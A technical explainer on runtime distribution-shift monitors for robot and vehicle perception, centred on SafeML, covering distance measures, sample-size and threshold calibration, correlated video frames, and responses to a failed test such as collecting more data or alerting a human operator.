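# Runtime responses to a failed distribution-shift test in robot perception

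## What the shift test measures and the three responses to its result

Robots, driverless cars and drones use learned models, called perception components, to turn sensor data into detections or classes such as "person" or "60 km/h sign". These components work well on data that resemble their training data and often badly on data that do not, so many designs add a runtime monitor, a second program that compares current sensor data with the training data. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) classifies such monitors as fault-tolerance mechanisms, which watch a learned component's inputs, behaviour and outputs and can trigger a mitigation when they detect an anomaly. A separate response policy, which must be set before the robot is deployed, determines which mitigation to use and when. It is a rule that maps test results, elapsed time and operators'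 replies to the system's next action.

A car might read traffic signs using a camera and a classifier trained mostly on sharp photographs. In fog, the signs look pale and grey, but the classifier still returns a class for each one. It may do so with high confidence, since deep networks often give confident wrong answers on data unlike their training data, as Rahman, Corke and Dayoub (2021) report in *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception*.

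The fog has produced a distribution shift, a difference between the data the model learned from and the data it meets in operation. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) distinguishes several kinds, which can be described using x for the image and y for its true label. In a covariate shift, p(x) changes while p(y|x) stays the same. The paper's examples include a blurred camera and heavier fog than the designers planned for. In a label shift, p(y) changes while p(x|y) stays the same, as when the car leaves town for the motorway and meets different signs in different proportions, though each sign looks the same as before. In a concept shift, p(y|x) changes while p(x) stays the same, as when the authorities give an old sign a new meaning. A monitor that compares images can defend against fog and dirty lenses, but designers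 need another method for concept shift because the images don't change.

### A batch of images and no labels

A shift test measures the distance between a reference set, which is a stored sample of trusted training data, and a window, which is the batch of recent operational samples that goes into one test. The test fails when this distance exceeds a threshold.

The reference set should stay as it was at the start. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) freezes the reference distribution of its text-classifier monitor at calibration and treats this as critical to the validity of its tests. If a robot kept adding new camera images to its reference set, it would add foggy ones too, and after an hour or so the test would count fog as normal.

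On the road, the car doesn't receive the true label for a sign, so the monitor cannot count mistakes. It can still compare new images with earlier ones, which doesn't require true labels. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) define the problem as deciding whether p(x) equals q(x), given labelled data from a source distribution p and unlabelled data from a target distribution q. The test does not directly measure errors, and many shifts are harmless.

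Many methods judge each image as it arrives. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) frames out-of-distribution detection, in its most general form, as a hypothesis test on a single sample. Such a test is useful for catching objects that were absent from the training data, but it is poorly suited to fog. One pale image is weak evidence of a shift because the training data also contain a few. Forty in a row are much stronger evidence, since pale images make up a far smaller share of the training data. *Combine and Conquer* (Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues, 2024) likewise finds single-sample detection suited to anomalies and badly suited to distribution shift.

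A test that compares whole distributions also cannot determine which distribution a particular sample belongs to, as Rabanser and colleagues point out. A failed test indicates that the window as a whole looks wrong, but not which sign the classifier misread, or whether it misread any. The response therefore has to cover all of the classifier's recent output.

### From two curves to one number

Suppose for now that the monitor reduces each image to a single number, its contrast on a scale from 0 to 1. The empirical cumulative distribution function (ECDF) of a sample gives, for any value z, the share of the sample at or below z. For a reference set of n values r₁, …, rₙ:

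$$\hat F_R(z) = \frac{\text{number of } r_i \le z}{n}$$

The curve starts at 0, climbs by 1/n at each data point and ends at 1. The window has a curve of its own, $\hat F_W(z)$. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is the largest vertical gap between the two:

$$D = \max_z \left| \hat F_W(z) - \hat F_R(z) \right|$$

In a small example, five reference images have contrasts of 0.50, 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90, and five images from the fog have contrasts of 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.65 and 0.75. The gap can change only at these ten values, so checking each of them is enough.

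| z | Reference curve | Window curve | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.6 | **0.6** |
| 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.60 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.65 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.70 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 0.80 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 0.90 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

D is 0.6 because three of the five foggy images have a contrast of 0.40 or less and none of the reference images does. With only five values on each side, two samples from the same distribution are 0.6 or more apart about 36% of the time, so this result alone is very weak evidence of a shift. The same distance between samples of a hundred each would leave no serious doubt that the distributions differ.

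The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance uses only the largest gap between the two curves. The Wasserstein distance is the area between them, so it also depends on how far the values have moved. In the example it is 0.24. If the fog thickens and the three palest images each lose another 0.10 of contrast, D stays at 0.6 while the Wasserstein distance rises to 0.30. The Anderson-Darling distance adds up weighted gaps along the curves, as *A New ECDF Two-Sample Test Statistic* (2020) explains, and the weights make it more sensitive to differences in the tails.

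An image is thousands of numbers, so somebody has to choose what to feed into the curves. Dadalto and colleagues compute one score per image that reflects how well the input suits the model, then run the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on the scores. Rabanser and colleagues compared several ways of reducing image data and got the best results with the outputs of an existing classifier. They also warn that any such reduction can hide the shift, because many different images map to the same output. For example, a contrast score would respond to fog but miss a sticker that turns a 3 into an 8.

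### How SafeML runs the comparison

The best-documented rule for responding to a failed shift test comes from SafeML, a family of monitors that Aslansefat, Sorokos and colleagues introduced in a 2020 paper of the same name. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025) lists uses of SafeML in intrusion detection, autonomous driving, object detection for robots and drone inspection of wind-turbine blades, and notes that DIN SPEC 92005, a German specification on machine-learning uncertainty, cites it.

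The procedure has an offline phase, in which everything has a trustworthy label, and an online phase, in which nothing does.

1. Offline, the developers train the classifier on trusted data. For each class they store the distribution of its features, so the 60 km/h signs have their own curves and the 80 km/h signs have theirs.
2. Online, a buffer collects incoming samples until there are enough for a reliable comparison.
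3. The classifier labels the buffered samples, and the monitor sorts them into groups by predicted label.
4. The monitor computes the curves for each group and measures their distance from the stored curves of the same class.
5. The size of the distance determines the response.

Step 3 can work even though the monitor sorts its evidence using labels from the model it is checking. MathWorks' *SafeML* page, written by the project's developers, describes these as untrusted labels. If the classifier reads a foggy 60 sign as an 80, the monitor groups it with the 80s. The sign does not look much like the stored 80s, so it increases the distance for that class.

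There is some evidence that distances are larger when a model makes errors. In *Keep your Distance*, Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2022) trained three models to recognise driving styles in the CARLA driving simulator, then measured how far the correctly and incorrectly classified data were from the training data. For a nearest-neighbour classifier, the mean Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance was 0.019 for correct cases and 0.083 for incorrect ones. For the other two models, the distance was about three times as large for incorrect cases as for correct ones.

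Sorting by class makes the test barely sensitive to label shift, which most designers will welcome. Extra 120 km/h signs on the motorway, for example, make one group larger without changing how its members look. The drawback is that the groups for rare signs fill slowly.

The 2020 paper tested the idea on small synthetic datasets and network-intrusion data, using the distances to estimate the classifier's accuracy without labels. On one synthetic set, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov estimate for a random forest was 0.93, which was a little below the true accuracy of 0.996 in the worst of ten validation folds and so erred on the safe side. The method overestimated accuracy most for the weakest model, a linear classifier that could not cope with the same data, estimating 0.77 when the true worst-fold accuracy was 0.51.

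*Towards Improving Confidence in Autonomous Vehicle Software* (Aslansefat, Kabir and colleagues, 2021) applies the method to images under the name SafeML II. It adds a check on the classifier itself to keep poor models out of the online phase. The paper uses the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a public collection of sign photographs in 43 classes, and its network reached about 98% accuracy on the test images. The method splits each 30 by 30 pixel image into red, green and blue layers and compares distributions pixel by pixel, using a buffer of 15 images. Fifteen mixed signs would leave most of the 43 classes empty, so a working car would have to fill the buffer class by class or wait much longer. The main illustration uses one class, the 60 km/h sign.

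SafeML II also filters the distances before step 5. It uses a bootstrap with 1,000 rounds of resampling to estimate each distance's p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a distance that large. The monitor keeps only distances with a p-value below 0.05. On the maps of pixel distances, this removed much of the noise from the background around the sign, but not all of it. Three colour layers of 900 pixels make 2,700 comparisons, so about 135 would pass the 0.05 threshold by chance even with no shift. Rabanser and colleagues deal with this by dividing the significance level by the number of tests.

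Which distance to use is still an open question. The 2020 paper rated Kolmogorov-Smirnov the most effective overall. In SafeML II, the Wasserstein distance gave the closest accuracy estimates for most of the five safety-critical sign classes compared. Farhad and colleagues found a suitable threshold setting for every distance they tried except Kolmogorov-Smirnov. These studies used different data and tasks, so it is sensible to compare the distances on one's own data before choosing one.

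### Accept, collect more, or bring in a human

The 2020 paper mostly describes two outcomes. If the distance is very low, the car continues; if it is greater, the system uses an alternative or notifies a human operator. A middle level appears only in the closing discussion, as "buffering data samples", which could simply mean waiting for the buffer to fill. The MathWorks page is clearer about this level. When the difference is low but not very low, the system can ask for more data and evaluate again. SafeML II makes this a full part of the procedure.

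In terms of distance, with a lower and an upper threshold, the rule is short.

- **At or below the lower threshold:** the system accepts the classifier's output and logs the comparison.
- **Between the thresholds:** the system collects more data and runs the test again.
- **Above the upper threshold:** the system raises an alarm at once and brings in a human.

On a clear day the sign reader stays in the lowest band. A light haze might put it in the middle one, where Aslansefat and colleagues would also let the car consult nearby vehicles, GPS or a stored map. In dense fog, if there is time, the driver takes over, or a remote operator does if the car has no steering wheel. The designer sets the thresholds, and SafeML's documentation states that the project defines no universally safe values.

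The SafeML II paper misstates its decision rule in the results section. Its description of the method uses confidence, which falls as the distance grows. The system accepts a decision when confidence is high and collects more data when confidence is slightly low. The results section replaces "confidence" with "distance measure", so that a decision is "accepted and trusted if the distance measure is higher than the predefined threshold". Implemented literally, this rule would trust decisions when the input differs most from the training data. The same error recurs two sentences later, where the system may request more data when the distance is 5% below the threshold. Replacing distance with confidence in both places makes the paper consistent with its own method and with the 2022 paper by Farhad and colleagues, including Aslansefat. In that paper, the system trusts the output when the distance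 is below the threshold, requests more data when it is slightly above, and takes another action, such as calling an operator, when it is significantly above.

The middle band is optional in practice. Farhad and colleagues described all three responses but tested a simpler version, in which anything beyond a single threshold triggers an action of the user's choice. A year later, Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2023) objected to hard thresholds altogether. Their paper, *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate*, replaces the yes-or-no result with a continuous estimate of uncertainty, so that a pedestrian detector could, for instance, tolerate less uncertainty near a school. Someone still has to decide how much uncertainty should make the car stop relying on its camera.

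### Escalation by size and by persistence

Escalation means moving to a stronger response. Either a single very large distance or a persistent run of modest failures can justify it. SafeML's published rule covers only the large distance, because its alarm depends on how far the current window lies from the reference set and not on earlier results. The system keeps a log to help improve it later, but does not use the log to make the next decision.

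Suppose the car drives through thin fog that lasts all afternoon. With illustrative thresholds of 0.2 and 0.4, successive windows give distances of 0.27, 0.25, 0.29 and 0.26. Each result falls between the thresholds, so the monitor collects more data and tests again, and it can repeat this until the fog lifts without alerting anyone. Extra samples don't end the loop, because they only give a more precise estimate of a real, moderate shift. One failure just above the lower threshold could be chance, but four in a row on fresh data are much harder to attribute to chance. At that point there is a strong case for alerting someone, even though no single distance came near the upper threshold.

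A policy that relied on persistence alone would react too slowly to a severe shift. If it waited for four failures before every alarm, a car in fog thick enough to hide the signs would drive through four windows of useless images first. Escalation by size is meant to avoid that delay, but it is not immediate either. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) points out that batch methods need a complete batch before they can compute a statistic or raise an alarm. Aslansefat and colleagues concede that SafeML II may handle a sudden shift badly in time-critical applications because of its buffer.

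The two kinds of alarm will often have different causes. A sudden jump to a huge distance suggests a covered lens, a broken camera or an attack. A distance that stays just out of bounds suggests weather, a slowly ageing sensor or a region whose signs look a little different. To raise both kinds, the monitor has to store how many tests in a row have failed and when the first of them failed, neither of which SafeML's rule needs.

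## Setting the sample size and the two thresholds

The thresholds of 0.2 and 0.4 in the fog example were illustrations. A designer has to choose real values for both, and has to set the window size first, because the distance that chance alone produces depends on how many samples the window holds. The first two SafeML papers left these numbers to experts' judgement. In their 2022 paper *Keep your Distance*, Farhad and colleagues introduced SafeML's first systematic procedure for choosing them.

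### Power analysis

Power is the probability that a test fails when a shift of a stated size is present. The significance level is the probability that it fails when there is no shift. In a power analysis, the designer chooses a power and calculates how many samples the test needs to reach it, given the significance level and the effect size, which measures how large the shift is.

Farhad and colleagues measured effect size with Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation. If the reference set is so large that its own sampling error hardly matters, a test on the mean needs roughly

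$$n \approx \left(\frac{z_\alpha + z_\beta}{d}\right)^2$$

samples, where $z_\alpha$ is 1.96 for a 5% significance level and $z_\beta$ is 0.84 for a power of 80%. To catch fog that lowers average contrast by half a standard deviation, the monitor needs about 32 images. For fog that lowers it by a fifth of a standard deviation, it needs about 196.

Someone therefore has to choose the smallest shift worth catching. For the sign reader, this would be the lightest fog that pushes accuracy below what the car can tolerate. Farhad and colleagues instead took the effect size from the difference between their training and testing sets. That difference is easy to compute, but it depends on which datasets the developers have, and it may be larger or smaller than the shift at which errors begin.

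### The driving-simulator experiment

The CARLA data came from three driver profiles. The safe driver stays 30% below the speed limit, obeys every sign and keeps 5 metres from other cars. The moderate driver travels at the limit, ignores half of the signs and keeps 3 metres. The dangerous driver exceeds the limit by 30%, ignores every sign and keeps 0 metres. The team tested the monitor on the nearest-neighbour classifier.

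Power analysis on each profile gave a required sample size of at most 91. The team multiplied this by 1.3 as a margin to get about 120, which matched their batches of 4 seconds at 30 frames a second.

To set the threshold, Farhad and colleagues started with the distance between the misclassified test data and a subsample of the training data. They then raised the threshold in steps of 0.1 standard deviation (0.002 for the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance) and plotted the rates of correct and false alarms at each step.

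For the moderate driver, the paper reports suitable settings for every distance except Kolmogorov-Smirnov. With the dangerous driver, the curves looked similar, but the trade-off between correct and false alarms was "exceptionally worse". The paper plots no results for the safe driver. Repeating the experiment in two other simulated towns gave similar results.

The scoring makes these results look better than they would on a road. A batch counted as good if the classifier got at least 96 of its 120 frames right, an accuracy of 0.8, and as bad only if it got every frame wrong. Batches in between counted as neither, so the curves show only how well the monitor distinguishes ordinary driving from total failure. Light fog would mostly produce these in-between batches, for which a threshold is hardest to set.

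The German traffic signs gave a cleaner result, with correct and incorrect classifications completely separable. This was also an easy case, because most of the errors came from a sign class that the network had never seen. The team had left that class out of training because the network, at 99.73% accuracy, made too few errors to test the monitor.

### How window size changes the critical distance

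The critical distance is the distance that two samples from the same distribution exceed only 5% of the time, or at whatever significance level the designer chooses. For the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test at the 5% level, with n samples in the window and m in the reference set, it is approximately

$$D_{\text{crit}} \approx 1.36\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{m}}$$

With 10,000 reference images, the formula gives these values:

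| Images in the window | Time to fill it at 30 frames a second | Critical distance |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.5 s | 0.35 |
| 120 | 4 s | 0.12 |
| 480 | 16 s | 0.06 |

Suppose contrast follows a bell curve and fog lowers it by half a standard deviation. The true gap between the two curves is then about 0.20. With a window of 15 images, the measured distance has to reach 0.35, so the test will miss this shift more often than not. With 120 independent images, it will catch the shift more than nine times in ten.

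Very large windows can fail the test because of real shifts that require no response. For example, an overcast morning might lower contrast by a fifth of a standard deviation without making the classifier any worse at reading the signs. The true gap would be about 0.08, and a window of 480 images would still fail at least three times in four.

The critical distance is a poor threshold by itself because it only indicates whether a difference is real, and with enough images almost every difference will exceed it. A designer can use it to choose the window size n, making n large enough that the critical distance falls well below the smallest harmful shift. The threshold should then be set at a distance that matters for the classifier's accuracy and stay there however many more images arrive.

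A small reference set also reduces sensitivity. The text-classifier monitor in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* used 100 or 200 scores for its frozen reference and the same number for each window. With 100 scores in each, the critical distance is 0.19. Increasing the reference to 10,000 scores would lower it to 0.14, and lowering it much further would require a larger window.

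These numbers may also explain why Kolmogorov-Smirnov did badly in the simulator. Even without a shift, a window of 120 is typically about 0.08 from a large reference set by chance, almost as far as the average of 0.083 for misclassified data. A threshold near 0.083 would therefore fail many windows that contain no shift. Whatever distance a designer uses, the calibration windows should be the same size as the windows in operation.

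In *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate*, the 2023 follow-up, Farhad and colleagues replaced the t-test behind their first power analysis with a method that uses the distances themselves. They draw random samples of correctly and incorrectly classified data and compare their distances with the critical value. A trial passes if the test accepts the correct samples and rejects the incorrect ones. They repeat this many times at each sample size and estimate power as the share of trials that pass.

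On the simulator data, this method gave 140 samples. The paper treats the closeness of this figure to the t-test's 120 as validation. But the t-test itself gave 91, and the 120 included the margin of 1.3, so the two methods were further apart than the comparison suggests. The new method also divides its significance level by the number of trials. The critical distance therefore grows with the number of simulations the designer runs, and the recommended sample size depends partly on that number.

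### Why 120 frames are not 120 samples

These calculations all assume independent samples, but consecutive video frames are far from independent. In 4 seconds, a car at 60 km/h travels about 67 metres, and the 120 frames its camera records may all show the same sign in the same light and mist.

The lag-one correlation, ρ, measures how closely each frame's value follows the one before. If the correlation dies away by the same factor with each further frame, the effective number of independent samples for estimating an average is about

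$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx n\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

With ρ at 0.9, 120 frames carry roughly as much information as 6 independent frames. Matching 120 independent frames would take about 2,280 frames, or 76 seconds of video.

The exact loss differs between a whole distribution curve and an average, but the practical effect is similar. With 6 independent images, the critical distance is about 0.5. A monitor that treats its 120 frames as independent and uses 0.12 will fail a large share of windows on clear days. The designer may then raise the threshold until the false alarms stop, without realising that the window holds too little information to detect fog.

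Recording more frames per second mainly adds near-copies, so it doesn't help. Spacing the frames out does help, but it makes the test slower. In the example above, frames one second apart would have a correlation of only about 0.04, so 120 of them would be nearly independent but would take two minutes to collect. For signs, counting each physical sign once would be better still, because ten photographs of one muddy sign are mostly evidence about that sign.

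The simplest precaution is to calibrate on continuous stretches of recorded driving that the developers kept out of training. The frames in each calibration window are then correlated as they are in operation, and the window's distance reflects that correlation. Shuffling the images first would remove the correlation and make the thresholds look safer than they are.

### Placing the lower threshold

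To set the lower threshold, the designer can collect many windows from conditions in which the classifier works acceptably, measure their distances and choose a high quantile. If 99% of these windows have a distance of 0.20 or less, about 1% of acceptable windows should fail at a threshold of 0.20. The measured distances already reflect the correlation between frames, so the designer doesn't need a formula to correct for it.

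The quantile is itself an estimate, and *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) proves a bound on how wrong it can be. The paper concerns language models, but the proof needs only independent calibration points, so it applies to window distances as well. If the designer sets the threshold to fail a share q of m calibration points, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true false-alarm rate is no higher than

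$$q + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

With q at 1%, δ at 5% and 1,000 windows, the rate is only guaranteed to stay below about 5.3%. With 10,000 windows, the bound falls to 2.4%. The true rate will usually be much closer to 1%, since the bound covers unlucky cases. Ten thousand 4-second windows are about 11 hours of driving, and they need to come from many days and roads because neighbouring windows resemble one another, just as neighbouring frames do. Collecting enough windows for rare sign classes will take much longer.

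The paper also warns that controlling false positives does not bound the rate of misses. With a threshold of 0.20, the test might rarely raise a false alarm on a clear day and still miss fog that badly reduces the classifier's accuracy. To measure the miss rate, the designer needs data on which the classifier does badly.

### Placing the upper threshold

The upper threshold marks the distance at which waiting for another window is no longer acceptable, so it should depend on the accuracy the system needs. *StaDRe and StaDRo* (Akram, Ambekar and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to find such a limit for forecasting models. The method splits validation data into sections, measures each section's distance from the training data and the model's error on it, and fits a curve through the results. The limit is the distance at which the curve reaches the worst acceptable performance.

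They tried this on share-price forecasts. For Google, with a maximum acceptable error of 500, the limit was a Wasserstein distance of about 1,630. The eight sections below the limit had errors of at most 284, and the three above it had errors of 620 or more. The limit for JP Morgan separated acceptable from unacceptable errors equally well. However, the sections came from the same validation data used to build the curve, so the test was easier than it would be on new data.

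For the sign reader, the developers could add fog to labelled photographs in small steps and record distance and accuracy at each step, using windows of the size used in operation. Suppose the car needs 90% accuracy and the fitted curve falls to 90% at a distance of 0.45. About half of all windows will do worse than the curve. If the worst tenth already fall to 90% at 0.40, 0.40 is the better upper threshold.

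A lower threshold of 0.20 leaves a middle band from 0.20 to 0.40, in which the monitor requests more data. If the calculation puts the upper threshold below the lower one, ordinary variation between windows is as large as the harmful shift, and no choice of thresholds will work. The designer then needs a larger window or features that respond more strongly to fog.

Testing a monitor on simulated fog gives little information about how it will handle snow, a cracked lens or a failing sensor. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) focus on this problem in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, which studies monitors that judge single images. They compare thresholds tuned on normal data alone with thresholds tuned on normal data plus the threat under test, other threats, or both. They argue that tuning on the threat under test assumes knowledge that developers would normally have used in training.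 A designer can imitate the case with other threats by tuning on fog and frost and keeping blur for the final check.

The threshold also depends on which score the designer optimises. Dang and colleagues began with F1, which combines precision, the share of rejected outputs that are wrong, with recall, the share of wrong outputs that the monitor rejects. In 116 of 864 experiments, the resulting threshold rejected every sample. They blame the imbalance between correct and incorrect cases. If 80 of 100 tuning images are errors, a monitor that rejects everything has a precision of 0.8, a recall of 1 and a high F1 of 0.89. They tried balancing the tuning data, and also tried optimising the geometric mean of recall and the share of correct outputs accepted, which is zero for a monitor that rejects everything.

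### SafeML II's settings

SafeML II uses a buffer of 15 images and a 5% margin for asking for more data, which Aslansefat and colleagues present as settings for experts to adjust. A designer who copies both unchanged, along with the filter that drops any distance with a p-value of 0.05 or more, will run into several problems.

The paper gives no power calculation for the buffer of 15. The network also misread 15 of the 450 test images for 60 km/h, so the buffer size may have been chosen partly for convenience. Fifteen independent images are enough to detect a heavy shift but too few to detect the moderate fog described above. Fifteen consecutive frames with a correlation of 0.9 carry about as much information as a single image.

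The 5% margin is too narrow for such a small buffer. If we correct the paper's reversed wording, the system asks for more data when the distance is up to 5% above the threshold. For a threshold of 0.35, this middle band would end at about 0.37. But the share of 15 images that falls below a given contrast has a standard deviation of up to 0.13 between windows, about seven times the width of the band. Few results would fall in the band, and most of those would be there by chance. The paper calls for a human when the distance is hugely different from the threshold but doesn't quantify this, so the response to a distance 20% above the threshold is unclear.

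Discarding distances with high p-values also interferes with the thresholds. With 15 images, a Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance must reach about 0.35 before its p-value falls below 0.05. Every distance that passes this filter therefore exceeds a lower threshold of 0.20, so the filter determines the result that the designer meant the threshold to determine.

On a clear day, the filter may drop every distance. SafeML II doesn't specify what should happen then, and the software could easily mishandle this case. In NumPy, Python's standard numerical library, the average of an empty list is "not a number", and any test of whether that value is above or below a threshold returns false. A rule written as "raise an alarm if the average distance is above 0.4" would therefore raise no alarm, and the car would keep driving. A rule that accepts output only if the average is below 0.2 would reject all of it.

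The policy should cover this case explicitly, and the right response depends on the test's power. If the window was large enough to catch the smallest harmful shift, say, at least 90% of the time, an empty list is reasonable evidence that no such shift is present, and the system can accept the output. If the window was too small for that, an empty list is inconclusive, and the system should collect more data, as it would for a distance in the middle band.

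Very small p-values can mislead too. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* applies SafeML to one traffic-sign image at a time and flags the image if the p-value in any colour channel is 0.01 or lower. Two signs that the classifier misread had p-values of 0.0000 in every channel, although their Wasserstein distances were between 0.0004 and 0.0006. The test uses the image's pixels as samples, and neighbouring pixels are highly correlated, so any single photograph is likely to differ significantly from the pooled pixels of a whole class. In the paper's ten test cases, the monitor flagged eight images, two of which the classifier had read correctly.

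### Replacing the threshold with an uncertainty estimate

In *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate*, Farhad and colleagues object to hard thresholds because these depend on several design choices, and one poor choice can make the monitor unreliable. Their continuous estimate gives the classifier's likely inaccuracy at a given distance.

They calibrate the estimate on batches that range from entirely acceptable to entirely unacceptable data. For each batch they measure the distance and the classifier's inaccuracy, then fit a quadratic curve that converts distance into inaccuracy. Distances below the smallest in the calibration data give an uncertainty of 0, and distances above the largest give 1. An uncertainty of 0.3 means that the classifier is probably wrong about 30% of the time.

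The team tested this on the German signs with 50 images per batch. They calibrated it on images with artificial fog and frost, then evaluated it on separate images with the same corruptions, with frost and snow, and with two kinds of blur. The monitor rejected batches with an estimated uncertainty above 0.5. Across six distance measures, it missed at most two bad batches with familiar corruptions and at most one with blur, though most sets had only about eight bad batches. It also rejected 5 to 17 acceptable batches with blur, so under unfamiliar conditions it wrongly rejected batches more often than it missed bad ones.

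A larger comparison again used fog and frost, and a batch counted as bad if its accuracy was below 0.6. Each cell in the table gives the number of batches rejected, the number rejected wrongly, and the number of bad batches missed, in that order.

| Distance | Uncertainty estimate | Thresholds from 2022 | Retuned thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 139 / 16 / 15 | 89 / 72 / 97 | 0 / 0 / 104 |
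| Anderson-Darling | 133 / 19 / 21 | 61 / 53 / 102 | 7 / 5 / 103 |
| Wasserstein | 129 / 20 / 27 | 517 / 353 / 0 | 71 / 61 / 100 |

The uncertainty estimate did far better than either set of thresholds, but there are two reasons for some caution about the figures. Correct rejections and misses should add up to the number of bad batches, which should be the same in every cell, but in this table the total varies from 104 to 164. The comparison also used the same corruptions that the team had used to calibrate the uncertainty estimate.

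A more basic problem with reading the table as a case against thresholds is that the uncertainty method also applies one. Its fitted curve always rises with distance, so rejecting every batch with an uncertainty above 0.4 means rejecting every batch beyond a particular distance. A SafeML threshold at that distance would have produced identical results. The retuned thresholds did badly because they were set at the wrong distances. The uncertainty method found a better cut-off by using data from the full range of accuracies.

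The method is still useful because a designer can read both thresholds from one curve. The lower could be the distance at which the classifier is probably wrong 10% of the time, and the upper the distance at which it is probably wrong 30% of the time. According to the paper, though, calibration for video has to use sliding windows, which may not cover the full range of accuracies.

### Calibration methods since 2025

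SafeML's software does not automate the choice of sample size or thresholds. Its *Python API reference* lists functions for distances and p-values but none for calibrating a threshold. The *Frequently asked questions* page advises users to choose the threshold after training the classifier, by counting false alarms and missed shifts in representative scenarios, and to check the buffer size against the data rate and the acceptable delay. The *Python quick start* adds that a distance is not a calibrated probability of failure.

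Recent work by project members has mostly applied the monitor to new settings. Dunn, Aslansefat and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Q-SafeML*, adapt it to quantum machine learning. They use predefined thresholds and describe threshold tuning as a remaining challenge. Nikolaou, Savva and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Partner Project*, run SafeML on a sliding window of images from search-and-rescue drones and link different confidence levels to different responses. This arrangement needs the same calibration as any set of thresholds.

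Outside the project, *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proposes a method for setting thresholds on single-sample scores from unlabelled operational data. It is meant for cases where normal data have drifted since training and recent data include some abnormal samples. The method estimates an upper limit on the abnormal share and adjusts the quantile accordingly. If the target false-alarm rate is 5% and up to 20% of recent samples may be abnormal, no more than 4% of the mixed stream should score above the threshold. The method sets each batch's threshold using only earlier batches, so a batch cannot influence its own result.

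This protects against false alarms as normal conditions change, but it could be dangerous for the sign reader. If 20 of the last 100 images are abnormal and have the 20 highest scores, a threshold that leaves 4 above it will miss the other 16. If fog affects every image, the method may raise the threshold until foggy images count as normal. A designer who wants the thresholds to follow slow changes, such as an ageing camera, would need to set a fixed limit on how far the thresholds can move and require new labelled data before moving them past it.

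## Requesting more data and testing again

When a distance falls between the two thresholds, SafeML collects more data and runs the test again. Which data to collect depends on why the test might have failed. The window of frames could be an unlucky sample, one sign could be dirty, the lens could be wet, or the whole road could be in fog. More frames from the same camera help rule out bad luck, but they can't show whether the lens is wet or the road is foggy.

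### What each kind of data can settle

| Additional data | Doubt it can settle | Doubt that remains |
|---|---|---|
| More frames added to the window | Whether chance produced the distance | Whether conditions changed partway through |
| A fresh window from the same camera | Whether the shift is still present | Whether the cause is the camera or the weather |
| Another viewpoint | Whether glare, an obstruction or one dirty sign caused the failure | Whether the camera itself is faulty |
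| A second sensor | Whether the fault lies in the first camera | Whether the classifier can cope with weather that affects both |
| A stored map | Which sign should stand at this spot | Whether someone has changed the sign since |
| A nearby vehicle's observation | Whether another camera gives the same reading | Whether both cars make the same mistake |

Suppose condensation on the lens puts the true distance at 0.30. The share of images that fall below a given contrast has a standard deviation of up to 0.05 with 120 independent images, and up to about 0.02 with 480. The longer window gives a better estimate of the distance, but the images are just as pale and the classifier is no more accurate on them. Improving its accuracy requires wiping the lens or switching to a different camera.

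Aslansefat and colleagues propose using a map or a neighbouring car to validate the classifier's decision. If the classifier reads a sign as 60 and the map also has a 60 there, the car has a good reason to accept that reading. The shift test on its images will still fail, so the policy should accept that one sign and keep the failed test on record. Agreement from a neighbouring car is weaker evidence if that car runs the same classifier in the same fog.

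The system can also alter the images it already has. *Monitor and Recover* (2025) describes SuperStAR, a method that applies a sequence of transforms to bring an image closer to the training distribution while preserving its meaning. Its developers evaluated it on image classifiers under weather changes and image corruptions. If the system picks transforms because they shrink the distance to the training distribution, a smaller distance on a retest is weak evidence that the classifier now identifies the signs correctly. The developers would have to check that separately on labelled foggy photographs.

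### Extending the old window or starting a new one

SafeML II's description leaves open whether new images join the old ones in the buffer or replace them. This makes a large difference when conditions have just changed. If a share w of the window comes from fog and the rest from clear conditions that match the reference set, then

$$F_W(z) - F_R(z) = w\,\bigl(F_{\text{fog}}(z) - F_R(z)\bigr)$$

at every contrast z, so the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is only w times what the fog alone would give.

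Suppose the car drives into fog with a true distance of 0.45, which is above the upper threshold of 0.40. The fog begins halfway through a window of 120 images, so that window gives about 0.23 and the monitor collects more data. If the monitor uses a fresh window of 120 images, the distance is 0.45 and the alarm sounds after 4 more seconds. If it adds new images to the old ones instead, successive tests give 0.34, 0.38, 0.39 and finally 0.41, and the alarm sounds after 16 seconds. The 60 clear images from before the fog therefore delay the alarm by 12 seconds. When the car leaves the fog, old foggy images would keep the test failing on a clear road.

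When conditions are steady, pooling old images with new ones makes it easier to detect a small shift that has been present throughout. Doubling the window from 120 to 240 independent images lowers the critical distance from 0.12 to 0.09. But the old window is a biased sample, because the monitor only retests when the first distance was high. If chance added 0.08 to that distance, a pooled window of twice the size keeps roughly half of the excess, while a fresh window has none. A designer can run both tests, using the newest window to catch sudden changes and the pooled one to catch slight ones, but each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm.

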